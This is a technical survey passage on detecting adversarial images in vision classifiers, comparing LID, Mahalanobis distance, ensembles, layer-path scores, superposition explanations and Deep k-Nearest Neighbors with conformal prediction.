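If one point has four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has four at 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8, the average distance is 2.5 for both, so a detector that averages distances gives both points the same score. But the estimated LID is 1.7 for the first and 8.5 for the second, because the second point's neighbours all lie at nearly the same distance, as is typical in high-dimensional spaces. Ma and colleagues give a similar example of two points with equal kernel density but LIDs of about 1.5 and 4.4.

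Ma's group expects attacked images to have a high LID because genuine images lie close to surfaces of much lower dimension than the space around them. An attacker can change every pixel, so the altered image is likely to leave its surface, and its neighbours will then come from several surfaces that together span more dimensions. The estimate also takes little computation. The group compared each image with a random batch of only 100 genuine ones and used the nearest 20 or 30. Such a small batch makes each estimate noisy, and larger batches improved detection.

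The group tested similar attacks on the same three datasets as Feinman's group. The table gives the AUC on CIFAR-10. "Optimisation" is a Carlini-Wagner-type attack, and the two versions of BIM are the ones Feinman's group used.

| Measure | Gradient step | BIM, stopped early | BIM, continued | JSMA | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.649 | 0.684 | 0.987 | 0.858 | 0.914 |
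| Density and dropout | 0.704 | 0.813 | 0.989 | 0.889 | 0.938 |
| LID | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.998 | 0.959 | 0.989 |

LID is best throughout, but its result for the optimisation attack has not carried over well to other networks. When Lee and colleagues tested LID on Carlini-Wagner images from CIFAR-10, it reached only 0.80 on a DenseNet (a network whose layers each receive the outputs of earlier ones) and 0.82 on a ResNet. *Unity is strength* reports almost the same figures. The attack settings may also have differed, so this is not strictly a failed replication, but 0.989 is a poor guide to LID's performance elsewhere.

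Another reason for caution is that, in Ma's CIFAR-10 network, LID worked best at the softmax output and was barely informative in the convolutional layers. Low softmax confidence might also detect attacks that stop just past a decision boundary. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) tested LID on attacks at several confidence levels and reported limits. It also found LID ineffective on adversarial images transferred from a different network.

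### Combining layers, and fitting on known attacks

Lee's and Ma's detectors compute a score at many layers and so need a rule for combining them. Both use logistic regression, which gives each layer's score sᵢ a weight βᵢ and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

P(adversarial) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(β₀ + β₁s₁ + … + βₗsₗ) ) )

To find the weights, the defender attacks a set of labelled images, computes the scores for the attacked and genuine versions, and adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. A layer whose score doesn't help gets a weight near zero. The defender therefore doesn't have to choose a layer by hand, but the detector now depends on examples of attacks, unlike the single-layer neighbour score.

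The usual test uses the same attack to fit the regression and to evaluate it. The regression can then learn how that attack affects each layer, including the direction of the effect, such as whether unusually high confidence suggests a clean input or an adversarial one. Real defenders rarely know which attack is coming, so the results can greatly overstate how well the detector would work in practice.

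Lee and colleagues measured the effect by fitting the weights on FGSM alone and testing on other attacks. The table shows the AUC for a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, first with weights fitted on the attack being tested and then with weights fitted on FGSM.

| Measure | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and softmax confidence | 0.968 → 0.031 | 0.681 → 0.683 | 0.587 → 0.532 |
| LID | 0.997 → 0.946 | 0.851 → 0.709 | 0.801 → 0.715 |
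| Mahalanobis | 0.998 → 0.995 | 0.834 → 0.834 | 0.873 → 0.880 |

The first row is Lee's variant of Feinman's detector, with softmax confidence in place of dropout uncertainty. Its AUC of 0.031 on BIM is much worse than guessing because its scores separated the two kinds of image well but ranked them in the wrong order.

Ma's group had already seen the same reversal. Their dropout detector, fitted on images attacked with a single gradient step, scored 0.027 on the 50-step version of BIM. They suggest that the 50 steps move an image so far past the decision boundary that disabling random units no longer changes the network's answer, so the prediction seems more certain than one for a genuine image. Softmax confidence probably failed in Lee's test for the same reason.

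The Mahalanobis detector was generally the most robust, but for a ResNet on SVHN, its AUC on DeepFool fell from 0.957 to 0.722 when it was fitted on FGSM instead of on DeepFool itself. Fitting on FGSM is also a fairly easy test of how well a detector handles unknown attacks, because FGSM and BIM use the network's gradients in much the same way.

### Joining several detectors

*Unity is strength* proposes ENAD, an ensemble that feeds the scores of several detectors into one logistic regression. The detectors are Mahalanobis, LID and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the genuine training activations and scores inputs by their position relative to it. ENAD combines them because each catches a substantial number of attacked images that the others miss.

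When its weights were fitted on the attack being tested, ENAD had the highest AUC in 22 of 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack, including one tie. The gain was largest on the attacks hardest to detect. For DeepFool attacks on a DenseNet with CIFAR-10 images, the three detectors alone had AUCs between 0.827 and 0.852, and the ensemble had 0.894. On FGSM, each detector alone was already near 0.99, so there was little room for improvement.

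Most of this advantage disappears when the weights are fitted on FGSM alone. ENAD is then best in only 7 of the 18 remaining combinations, and the one-class detector on its own is best in 9. In the worst case, BIM on CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet, Mahalanobis alone reaches 0.981 and the ensemble 0.603. LID reaches 0.315 in that test, but it had seemed useful on FGSM, so the regression presumably gave it enough weight to lower the ensemble's score. *Unity is strength* acknowledges that choosing weights for unknown attacks may be impossible, and suggests voting or plain averaging instead.

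The one-class detector's results also hint at why Mahalanobis distance works. Whitening the activations first raised the detector's AUC on Carlini-Wagner images from 0.826 to 0.902 in one setting. Whitening magnifies the directions in which genuine examples hardly vary, and other researchers have conjectured that Mahalanobis distance works because of those same directions. If they are right, PCA can do harm by discarding those directions, which may partly explain why it reduced accuracy in OverFeat's late layers.

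A more elaborate approach feeds an input and its neighbours to a second network. In *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* (2021), Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues keep a reference set of genuine images and an attacked copy of each. For each new input, they find its five nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer, then those neighbours' own neighbours. They link all of these to the input, and link them to one another according to a fitted function of distance. A graph attention network, which combines information along these links, then classifies the whole graph as genuine or adversarial.

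On CIFAR-10, this method gave an AUC of 0.914 on PGD and 0.897 on Carlini-Wagner when the detector was trained on the same attack. Training on Carlini-Wagner alone reduced the AUC on PGD to 0.631. The drop was smaller on ImageNet, from 0.984 to 0.896. Each image took about 1.5 seconds, which is too slow for many uses.

Abusnaina and colleagues also tested a neighbour-label detector that uses only the last hidden layer. On ImageNet it barely beat guessing, with an AUC of 0.51 to 0.52 on FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. For PGD, this matches the collapse that Carrara's group saw at the end of InceptionV3. Steering does not explain the failure on FGSM, but the attacks were untargeted, and many probably moved images into similar-looking classes, where neighbours do little to reveal an attack.

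### Results on current vision models

Recent work has applied these measures to models such as CLIP, which have no fixed list of classes. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues therefore compute the Mahalanobis distance from a single mean for all genuine images, and kernel density without class labels. Both now measure how unusual an image is overall instead of how badly it fits its label. In their design, LID still needs a logistic regression over several layers, whereas the others need only a threshold.

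They also give a reason to expect distances to work on vision-language models. Representations in these models vary mostly along a few directions, more so than in an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. An attack tends to push an image into directions along which genuine images vary little, which increases its expected distance from a random genuine image. In theory that should favour Mahalanobis distance, which gives those directions the most weight.

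Vashagh and Razavi-Far's comparison does not support this, at least when the attacker takes the detector into account. The table gives the AUC for one version of CLIP, averaged over PGD, Carlini-Wagner and an attack that warps the image.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.692 | 0.738 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.693 | 0.732 |
| Kernel density | 0.689 | 0.752 |
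| LID | 0.656 | 0.648 |

The first three are practically tied on CIFAR-10 and within 0.02 of one another on STL-10. LID is clearly worse on both. Vashagh and Razavi-Far generated a separate attack against each detector, so small gaps may only mean that one attack worked slightly better than another. Processing an image took only slightly longer with the neighbour distance (6.0 milliseconds) or Mahalanobis (6.1) than with softmax confidence alone (5.9).

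Two other papers tested Mahalanobis distance on different problems, with opposite results. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) examines images with unusually large alterations, using a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of genuine images, Mahalanobis distance caught all the altered images and softmax confidence caught none, but an attacker who knew about the detector reduced its detection rate to zero. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that Mahalanobis distance was less accurate on medical scans and raised more false alarms than the paper's own method, which adds noise to the image and monitors the output. For one of the three networks, a vision transformer, the Mahalanobis detector used only one layer because more would have taken too much computation. This put it at a disadvantage, but it also did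 worse on the other two networks, where it used three layers.

### Choosing a measure

For a classifier with fixed classes, Mahalanobis distance is the natural method to try first. It held up best when the attack was unfamiliar, and it needs very little memory. With 1,000 classes and 256 numbers per image, the means and the covariance matrix take up about 1.3 megabytes, compared with about a gigabyte for a million stored training images. Adding a class later only requires a new mean and an updated matrix. The layer has to be small, though. The covariance matrix for OverFeat's full pool5 activations would have 1.4 billion entries, but averaging each grid first reduces that to about a million.

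Its weakness is that it assumes each class forms a single cluster. If a class called "vehicle" contains cars and trains in two separate clusters, its mean may lie in the empty space between them, and an image that landed on that mean would get a perfect score. Kernel density and neighbour searches can handle such a class because they compare an image with individual training examples. Neighbour searches are usually easier to set up, since results tend to be less sensitive to the number of neighbours than to the kernel bandwidth.

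LID is harder to recommend on this evidence. It can detect a difference that density misses, but its early results have not generalized well, and it usually relies on weights fitted to known attacks. ENAD and the neighbourhood graph are also limited by their reliance on known attacks, so they best suit a defender who has examples of the attacks being used and can refit the detector when those attacks change.

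## Following an input from layer to layer

A single-layer score depends on choosing the right layer, and the best layer changes with the attack. Using many layers avoids that choice and can also show how an attacked image moves from its true class to the wrong one, which no single layer can show. The Mahalanobis and LID detectors combine layers too, but they don't record which class the image is close to in each layer, so they can miss this change.

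### Distances to every class

In their paper on feature distance spaces, Carrara and colleagues describe an image by its distance from every class at every layer. They measure each distance to a reference point for the class at that layer, and they try both centroids and medoids as reference points. The centroid is the average of the activations of the class's training images. The medoid is the activations of the training image with the smallest total distance to the others in its class. If five images produce the activations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 on a single unit, the centroid is 6, which matches none of the images, and the medoid is 3.

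A new image then gets one list of distances per layer. If o is its representation at a layer and p₁ to p_C are the reference points of the C classes there, the list is

e = ( d(o, p₁), d(o, p₂), …, d(o, p_C) )

Carrara's group tried Euclidean distance and cosine similarity for d. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitude. The group used ResNet-50, which has 16 main blocks, with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so after global average pooling each image became 16 lists of 1,000 numbers.

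Suppose, for example, that a network has three layers of one unit each and two classes, cat and dog. The cat reference point is at 0 in every layer, while the dog reference point is at 2, then 6, then 10, because each layer separates the classes further. The table lists the distances to the cat and dog reference points in each layer for a genuine dog and for a cat that an attacker has altered to get the label "dog".

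| Layer | Genuine dog (to cat, to dog) | Altered cat (to cat, to dog) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2, 0.8 | 0.7, 1.3 |
| 2 | 5.0, 1.0 | 2.5, 3.5 |
| 3 | 9.5, 0.5 | 9.0, 1.0 |

At layer 3 the two images look similar. At layer 1 the altered image is closer to cat, but the classes are so close together there that some genuine dogs would be too. The whole path is more informative, because the image stays closer to cat for two layers and then jumps almost all the way to dog. Layer 2 alone would have been enough to detect this attack, but another attack might move the image closer to dog earlier, leaving layer 2 looking normal.

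Carrara and colleagues classify the paths with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a sequence one item at a time and updates a fixed-length summary, here 100 numbers, at each step. After the sixteenth block, a final unit turns the summary into a probability that the image is adversarial. They compare the LSTM with an ordinary two-layer network that receives all 16,000 distances at once. The ordinary network has 1.6 million weights, while the LSTM has 0.4 million because it reuses the same weights at every block.

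### How well the paths separate attacks

Carrara's group split the 1,000 development images from the 2017 attack competition into 700 for training, 100 for validation and 200 for testing. They attacked the images with L-BFGS, FGSM, BIM, PGD and MI-FGSM, a version of BIM that keeps a running average of past gradients to steady its direction. All the attacks except L-BFGS had budgets of 20, 40, 60 and 80 brightness levels. The table gives the AUC on the test images.

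| Detector | Reference point | Distance | L-BFGS | FGSM | BIM | PGD | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | medoid | cosine | 0.854 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| LSTM | medoid | Euclidean | 0.743 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Two-layer | medoid | cosine | 0.551 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| Two-layer | medoid | Euclidean | 0.681 | 0.976 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| LSTM | centroid | cosine | 0.709 | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.930 |
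| LSTM | centroid | Euclidean | 0.482 | 0.854 | 0.819 | 0.816 | 0.872 |
| Two-layer | centroid | cosine | 0.388 | 0.694 | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.962 |
| Two-layer | centroid | Euclidean | 0.626 | 0.820 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 1.000 |

With medoids, every detector is nearly perfect on the four gradient-sign attacks, so the detectors differ clearly only on L-BFGS. The best setting reaches an equal-error accuracy of about 80% on L-BFGS and 99% on the others. Its AUC is 0.988 when all attacks are pooled, but only 200 of the 3,254 attacked test images came from L-BFGS. Weighting each attack equally lowers the AUC to 0.968.

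Carrara and colleagues attribute the LSTM's lead over the two-layer network on L-BFGS mainly to its smaller number of weights, which leaves less room for overfitting, so the lead may not show that the order of the layers matters. The experiment also has no single-layer version, so it can't show how much the path adds. The neighbour score on OverFeat reached 86.5% on L-BFGS using one layer and no examples of attacks. The networks and images were different, but that result gives no reason to think a path is better against this attack.

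The advantage of medoids over centroids is large, and the paper doesn't explain it. Class averages in the early layers may all lie close together, since most classes share the same colours and textures, in which case a thousand distances to them would contain little more information than one. Medoids are individual images and lie further apart, so the distances to them would fix a representation's position much more precisely. If so, the detector may be learning where attacked images lie in general, which wouldn't require their representations to cross from one class to another.

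The training data make this worry more serious. The LSTM was trained on the same five attacks and budgets used in the test, and none of the genuine images contained random noise. A detector that recognised only the graininess caused by changes of 20 levels or more could have done well on most of the test. Also, none of the attackers knew about the detector.

Annett, Andersen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks Through Neural Activations*, tried a simpler path score that needs no attacks for training. At each layer they check whether the nearest class centroid belongs to the predicted class, and then take a weighted average of the answers:

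S = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here aᵢ is 1 if the nearest centroid at layer i matches the prediction and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the layer's weight. With weights of 1, 2 and 3 in the example above, the genuine dog scores 1 and the altered cat scores 3/6 = 0.5. As expected, Annett's group found that, on average, correctly classified images moved closer to the centroid of their predicted class in later layers, while attacked images tended to move away from it.

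However, the score was weak as a filter for single images. On MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, it had an AUC of 0.74 on Carlini-Wagner and 0.66 on FGSM. Annett and colleagues first reduced each layer's activations to two dimensions, which may have discarded much of the useful information. They report AUCs of 0.0067 and 0.085 for a baseline that uses only the network's output probabilities. As in Lee's test, values this far below 0.5 suggest that the ranking was reversed, so the baseline separated the inputs better than its AUCs imply.

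### The connections that carry a decision

A path can also consist of the connections that produced the answer, which *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (Qiu, Leng and colleagues, 2019) calls the effective path. The idea comes from software engineering, where compilers record which sequences of instructions a program runs most often.

Qiu's group extract the path backwards, starting from the output unit of the predicted class. Each connection into that unit contributes an activation from the previous layer multiplied by a weight. They rank these contributions and keep the smallest set that adds up to at least a share θ of the unit's value, normally half. If a unit has the value 10 and its inputs contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1, the two largest are enough, because they add up to 7 and the threshold is 5. Both connections join the path, and the procedure repeats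 for the two units they come from, and so on back to the input.

The path of a class is the union of the paths of all its correctly classified training images. To score a new image, Qiu and colleagues calculate the share of connections in its path that also belong to the path of its predicted class. If the image's path has 50 connections in some layer and 45 of them are in the class path, its similarity at that layer is 0.9.

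This can only work if different classes use different connections. In LeNet, a small digit classifier, the paths of two digits shared on average about half of their combined connections. The fraction was 0.6 for 5 and 8, which have similar shapes, and around 0.35 for 1 compared with the other digits. As with the neighbour score, an attack that changes the prediction to a similar class should be harder to detect.

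In AlexNet, the paths of attacked images were less similar to their class than those of genuine images, and the drop followed almost the same pattern for every attack. It was largest in the middle of the network, around the boundary between the convolutional layers and the final ones. Qiu's group also extracted a second path, starting from the runner-up class. In an attacked image the runner-up is often the true class, so this path tends to be more similar to its class than usual. Their score is a weighted sum of the main path's similarities across all layers, minus a weighted sum for the runner-up's path. They fitted the weights on 10% of the attacked images and tested on the rest. The table gives the AUC.

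| Network | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| AlexNet | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

None of these figures is outstanding, but they vary little between attacks. DeepFool, which the distance measures often struggled to detect, is about as easy to detect here as FGSM. BIM is the hardest to detect on the two larger networks, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to the runner-up path. That makes sense if BIM keeps perturbing the input after the label flips and pushes the true class out of second place.

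Qiu's group also fitted the score's weights on a few kinds of attack and then added the others one at a time. The score was already fairly good at detecting the kinds they had not yet added. About 100 examples were enough for the weights to settle, presumably because there are so few weights.

Extracting a full path takes 1.4 seconds per image on AlexNet and 68 seconds on ResNet-50, far too slow for a busy service. Extracting only the part in the last few layers reduces this to 0.4 and 0.8 seconds. On AlexNet, using only the last three layers made almost no difference to detection, except for images of random noise, where detection needed a fourth layer.

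### Which parts of the image drive the response

Amirian, Schwenker and Stadelmann (2018), in *Trace and Detect Adversarial Attacks on CNNs using Feature Response Maps*, propagate the activations of the last convolutional layer back through the network to the pixels. This produces a map of the image that is brightest where the pixels contributed most. The bright area was usually small and concentrated for clean photographs, and it was broader for attacked copies.

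To turn this into a score, Amirian's group convert the map to grey, divide it into patches of 3 by 3 pixels and compute the entropy of each patch:

S = −Σ h · log₂ h

h stands for the entries of the patch's normalised histogram, which sum to one. The entropy measures how spread out the values are. It is 0 if a single entry equals 1, and 2 if four entries equal 1/4 each. The detector, which needs no training on attacks, averages the entropy over all patches and compares the result with a threshold.

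Amirian and colleagues tested the detector on VGG19 with ImageNet photographs. At a threshold that flags 1% of genuine images, it caught 95.4% of FGSM images, 93.6% of DeepFool images and 91.7% of images in which the attacker had changed only one pixel. It also caught 93.4% of images from the boundary attack, which starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original. The average AUC was 0.990.

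These results are remarkable for a single threshold, and well above what the Mahalanobis distance achieved on DeepFool with fitted weights. The one-pixel result is the hardest to understand because the score is an average over the whole map, so one altered pixel would have to change the map's texture across much of the image. That might happen if the network's response becomes less focused whenever it is wrong, but then the detector should also flag ordinary mistakes. The experiment used only one network, and like the effective-path tests, it used standard attacks whose objectives included no term for evading the detector.

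### Interference between features

None of these methods explains where the trace it measures comes from. One explanation, studied in new experiments since 2025, is superposition. Researchers who study networks' inner workings often treat a feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in a layer's activation space. A layer with 512 units has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. It can represent many more features if their directions overlap slightly and few are active at once.

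Overlap causes interference. If the layer's representation is h, and feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, then reading off feature j gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i

Interference is the sum of the small amounts that other active features add to a feature's apparent strength. Suppose the direction for "dog" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 unrelated features. If one of these is active at a strength of 0.1, it adds 0.01 to the apparent strength of "dog", which hardly matters. If an attacker activates all 100 at that strength, together they add 1. Goodfellow's group applied the same arithmetic to pixels instead of features.

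Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, first tested the idea on tiny networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. The rarer each feature is in the training data, the more features such a network packs in. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks at different levels of rarity and found that vulnerability to attack generally rose with superposition, except for one dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

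They then tried the reverse and trained the networks on attacked inputs (adversarial training). This reduced superposition, and the average interference between features was about half that in ordinary networks. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

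In a real network, nobody knows the full list of features, so the evidence is less direct. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few directions chosen from a large learned set. The autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for versions of ResNet18 with stronger adversarial training, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. They could not change superposition in ResNet18 directly, so they could not test whether it causes the vulnerability there.

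The same tool shows how an attack changes the activations. The table gives the average number of active features per image at successive stages of ResNet18.

| Stage | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

PGD nearly triples the number of active features at the last stage. The standard errors, calculated from 100,000 images, imply standard deviations of roughly 22 for clean images and 36 for PGD, so the two groups should hardly overlap. Counting active features might therefore detect this attack well, though Gorton and Lewis didn't test it. The count at the last stage wouldn't help detect FGSM, whose effect is clearest in the first two rows.

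Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, go further and predict the attacks themselves. They built small linear networks in which the input contains separate evidence for each class, and more classes than units compete for space in the middle. If W is the matrix that maps the input to the middle layer, and w_s and w_t are the directions for the source and target classes, the best small change to the input is proportional to

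Wᵀ (w_t − w_s)

This formula changes the input for every class whose direction overlaps with w_t − w_s, even if the class is unrelated to the source or target. Changes found by PGD matched the prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This match is not very surprising, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between two logits, and PGD follows gradients in any network.

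Removing superposition is a better test. When the middle layer had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. In this simple setting, superposition is enough to create adversarial inputs.

Results from the small networks may also explain why an attack made for one network often works on another. Networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes differently when the evidence for different classes varied independently in the training data, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the data contained strong correlations between classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred.

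Stevinson's group then studied vision transformers, a common type of image network, and narrowed the layer just before the output. They used only the final weights to predict how an attack from truck to car should raise or lower the scores of other classes, such as ship and horse. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation. The two-dimensional network was also a poor classifier, with 59% accuracy compared with 89%.

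So interference in the final layer explains little about attacks on the more ordinary version of this network. It could still matter in earlier layers, which are much harder to study because their features have no labels. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, and they allow for other causes.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* presents evidence against a simple link. If superposition makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should always reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this using a count of "effective features". They work out what share pᵢ of a sparse autoencoder's total activation belongs to each feature and compute

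F = exp( −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ )

F is 4 when four features have equal shares, but only about 1.2 when one has a share of 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each. F divided by the number of units measures superposition.

Adversarial training raised this count to as much as twice its original value with two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% with ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. The drop that Gorton and Lewis found on ImageNet fits this pattern, since a task with 1,000 classes leaves little spare capacity. The increase on easy tasks counts against the claim that more superposition means more vulnerability. It counts less against the weaker claim that *some* arrangements of overlapping features are dangerous, because a robust network could have more features but keep the harmful overlaps small.

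### Real but fragile patterns

The main rival explanation attributes adversarial inputs to the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that images contain patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label. Training for accuracy encourages a network to use these patterns, and an attacker can reverse them with a small change to the image.

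For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after the attacker makes the worst change the budget allows. Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.2 for one feature and 2 for another, and the attacker can lower either average by 0.5. The averages become −0.3 and 1.5, so both features are useful but only the second is robust.

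Their best-known experiment tested whether attacks contain such patterns. Ilyas's group altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training images look mislabelled. They trained a new network on these images, and its accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled images was 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing.

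The alterations could have introduced faint traces of visible, robust features of the new class. A second version of the experiment addresses this by giving all images of one class the same wrong label, such as "cat" for every altered dog. Learning from the visible content then leads the network to wrong answers, yet it still scored 43.7%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, networks trained on the first and second versions scored 87.9% and 64.4%. These results would be hard to explain if the changes were meaningless noise.

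Some attacks exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from attacks that add or remove real patterns. Ilyas and colleagues mention an example by Nakkiran, who built adversarial images from which a new network learns nothing that carries over to ordinary images.

The two explanations may be compatible. Gorton and Lewis account for the relabelling experiment within their own explanation by arguing that an attack activates a mixture of interfering but useful features, from which a new network can learn. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) takes a middle position, in which some fragile patterns are entangled with robust features while others are independent quirks of the dataset. The main disagreement is about where the fragility comes from. Ilyas's group attribute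 it to the data, whereas Stevinson's group argue that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how its direction overlaps with those of other features.

This disagreement affects which detector is likely to work. If an attack works through interference, it should activate combinations of features that natural images don't produce, so a distance score has a good chance of catching it. If it adds real patterns of the target class, the late activations may look normal for that class, and a detector has to find the conflict with earlier layers or with the neighbours' labels. There is some evidence for both. PGD activated far too many features at the end of ResNet18, but the iterated attack on InceptionV3 left images among ordinary training images of the wrong class. When the kind of attack is unknown, it is probably best to combine a distance score with one that uses labels.

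## Turning neighbours into a calibrated confidence

Neighbour scores, distances and path scores have arbitrary scales. For example, the basenji that OverFeat classified as an Arctic fox had a neighbour score of 0.13. Whether 0.13 is worrying depends on the scores that genuine photographs usually get, which vary with the layer, the number of neighbours and the network. A threshold turns the score into a yes or no, but doesn't show how unusual the input is.

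One remedy is to compute the same score for a few hundred labelled examples that the network did not train on, called the calibration set, and see where the new input ranks among them. If only 2% of these examples fit their true labels at least as badly as the input fits its predicted label, the input is unusual, whatever the units of the score. Training examples would not work for this comparison because the network has already been fitted to them, and each is its own nearest neighbour. Papernot and McDaniel built Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN) on this comparison, using neighbours from every layer.

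### From neighbours to credibility

The defender first runs all the training examples through the trained network and stores their representations at each layer. For a new input x, DkNN finds the k training examples with the most similar representations at each layer (by cosine similarity) and notes their labels. The early layers in Papernot and McDaniel's networks have tens of thousands of units, so comparing x with every training example would be slow. DkNN therefore uses locality-sensitive hashing, which gives each representation a short code that similar representations tend to share, and compares x only with the examples that share its code.

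The next step is to measure how badly each possible label j fits. This is the nonconformity, the number of neighbours, over all layers, that have some other label:

α(x, j) = Σ over all layers λ of the number of labels in Ω_λ that differ from j

Ω_λ is the list of the k neighbours' labels at layer λ. With l layers, the nonconformity is 0 if every neighbour has label j and l × k if none does.

DkNN computes the same quantity for each calibration example with its true label, which gives a list A of ordinary scores. The p-value of label j is the share of those scores that are at least as high as the input's:

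pⱼ(x) = (number of scores in A with α ≥ α(x, j)) / (number of scores in A)

Three outputs follow from the p-values:

- prediction = the label with the largest p-value
- confidence = 1 − the second-largest p-value
- credibility = the largest p-value

The prediction therefore comes from the neighbours and, unlike in Carrara's detector, can differ from the network's own answer.

### Why confidence and credibility differ

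Suppose a network has three layers and two classes, cat and dog, and k = 5. Ten calibration images have nonconformity scores of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 7. The table shows a clean cat picture and an attacked one.

| Image | Cat neighbours at layers 1, 2, 3 | α for cat | α for dog | p for cat | p for dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 4, 5, 5 | 1 | 14 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Attacked cat | 4, 3, 0 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0.1 |

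The clean cat has one dog among its fifteen neighbours, so its nonconformity is 1 for "cat" and 14 for "dog". Seven of the ten calibration scores are 1 or more, so the p-value for "cat" is 0.7. None is 14 or more, so the p-value for "dog" is 0. DkNN predicts "cat" with a confidence of 1.0 and a credibility of 0.7.

The attacked cat image's neighbours are mostly cats in the first layer and mostly dogs in the last. Eight of its fifteen neighbours across the layers are dogs, so the label "dog" has a nonconformity of 7, and only one calibration image scored that high. The label "cat" has a nonconformity of 8, which no calibration image reached. DkNN therefore predicts "dog" with a confidence of 1.0 and a credibility of 0.1.

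The two numbers differ because confidence depends only on the runner-up label. A confidence of 1.0 means that the input fits the runner-up label worse than any calibration image fits its own label. The input can still fit the winning label badly, and only credibility measures that fit.

In this example, confidence is 1.0 for every possible input, so it can't distinguish one input from another. The two labels share fifteen neighbours, so the runner-up has at most seven and its nonconformity is at least 8, which is above the highest calibration score of 7. Adding more classes doesn't change this, because a runner-up can never have more than half of the neighbours. Confidence falls only if some calibration examples have at least half of their own neighbours in other classes, which is rare when the network is accurate. This probably explains why Papernot and McDaniel measured high confidence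 on a large majority of inputs and based their evaluation on credibility.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Ranking an input against earlier examples in this way is called conformal prediction. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) describes the original form, in which each newly labelled example is added to the past examples before the next prediction. DkNN uses the "inductive" form with a fixed calibration set, which avoids retraining the network for every input.

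The user picks an error rate δ, and the method returns every label with a p-value above δ. This prediction set is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − δ.

The argument depends only on how the scores rank. If 99 calibration examples and one new input come from the same source, and all 100 are scored with their true labels, the new input's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The chance that it is among the five worst is therefore 5%. A prediction set that leaves out a label only when its score is among the five worst will miss the true label at most 5% of the time.

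This argument doesn't require the network to be accurate or the score to be sensible. The guarantee would hold even with random numbers as nonconformity scores, but the prediction sets would then contain nearly every label. Good internal representations make the sets smaller and more useful, but don't strengthen the guarantee.

The argument does count the new input among the 100, which the DkNN formula leaves out. Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, use the corrected version:

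pⱼ(x) = (number of scores in A with α ≥ α(x, j) + 1) / (number of scores in A + 1)

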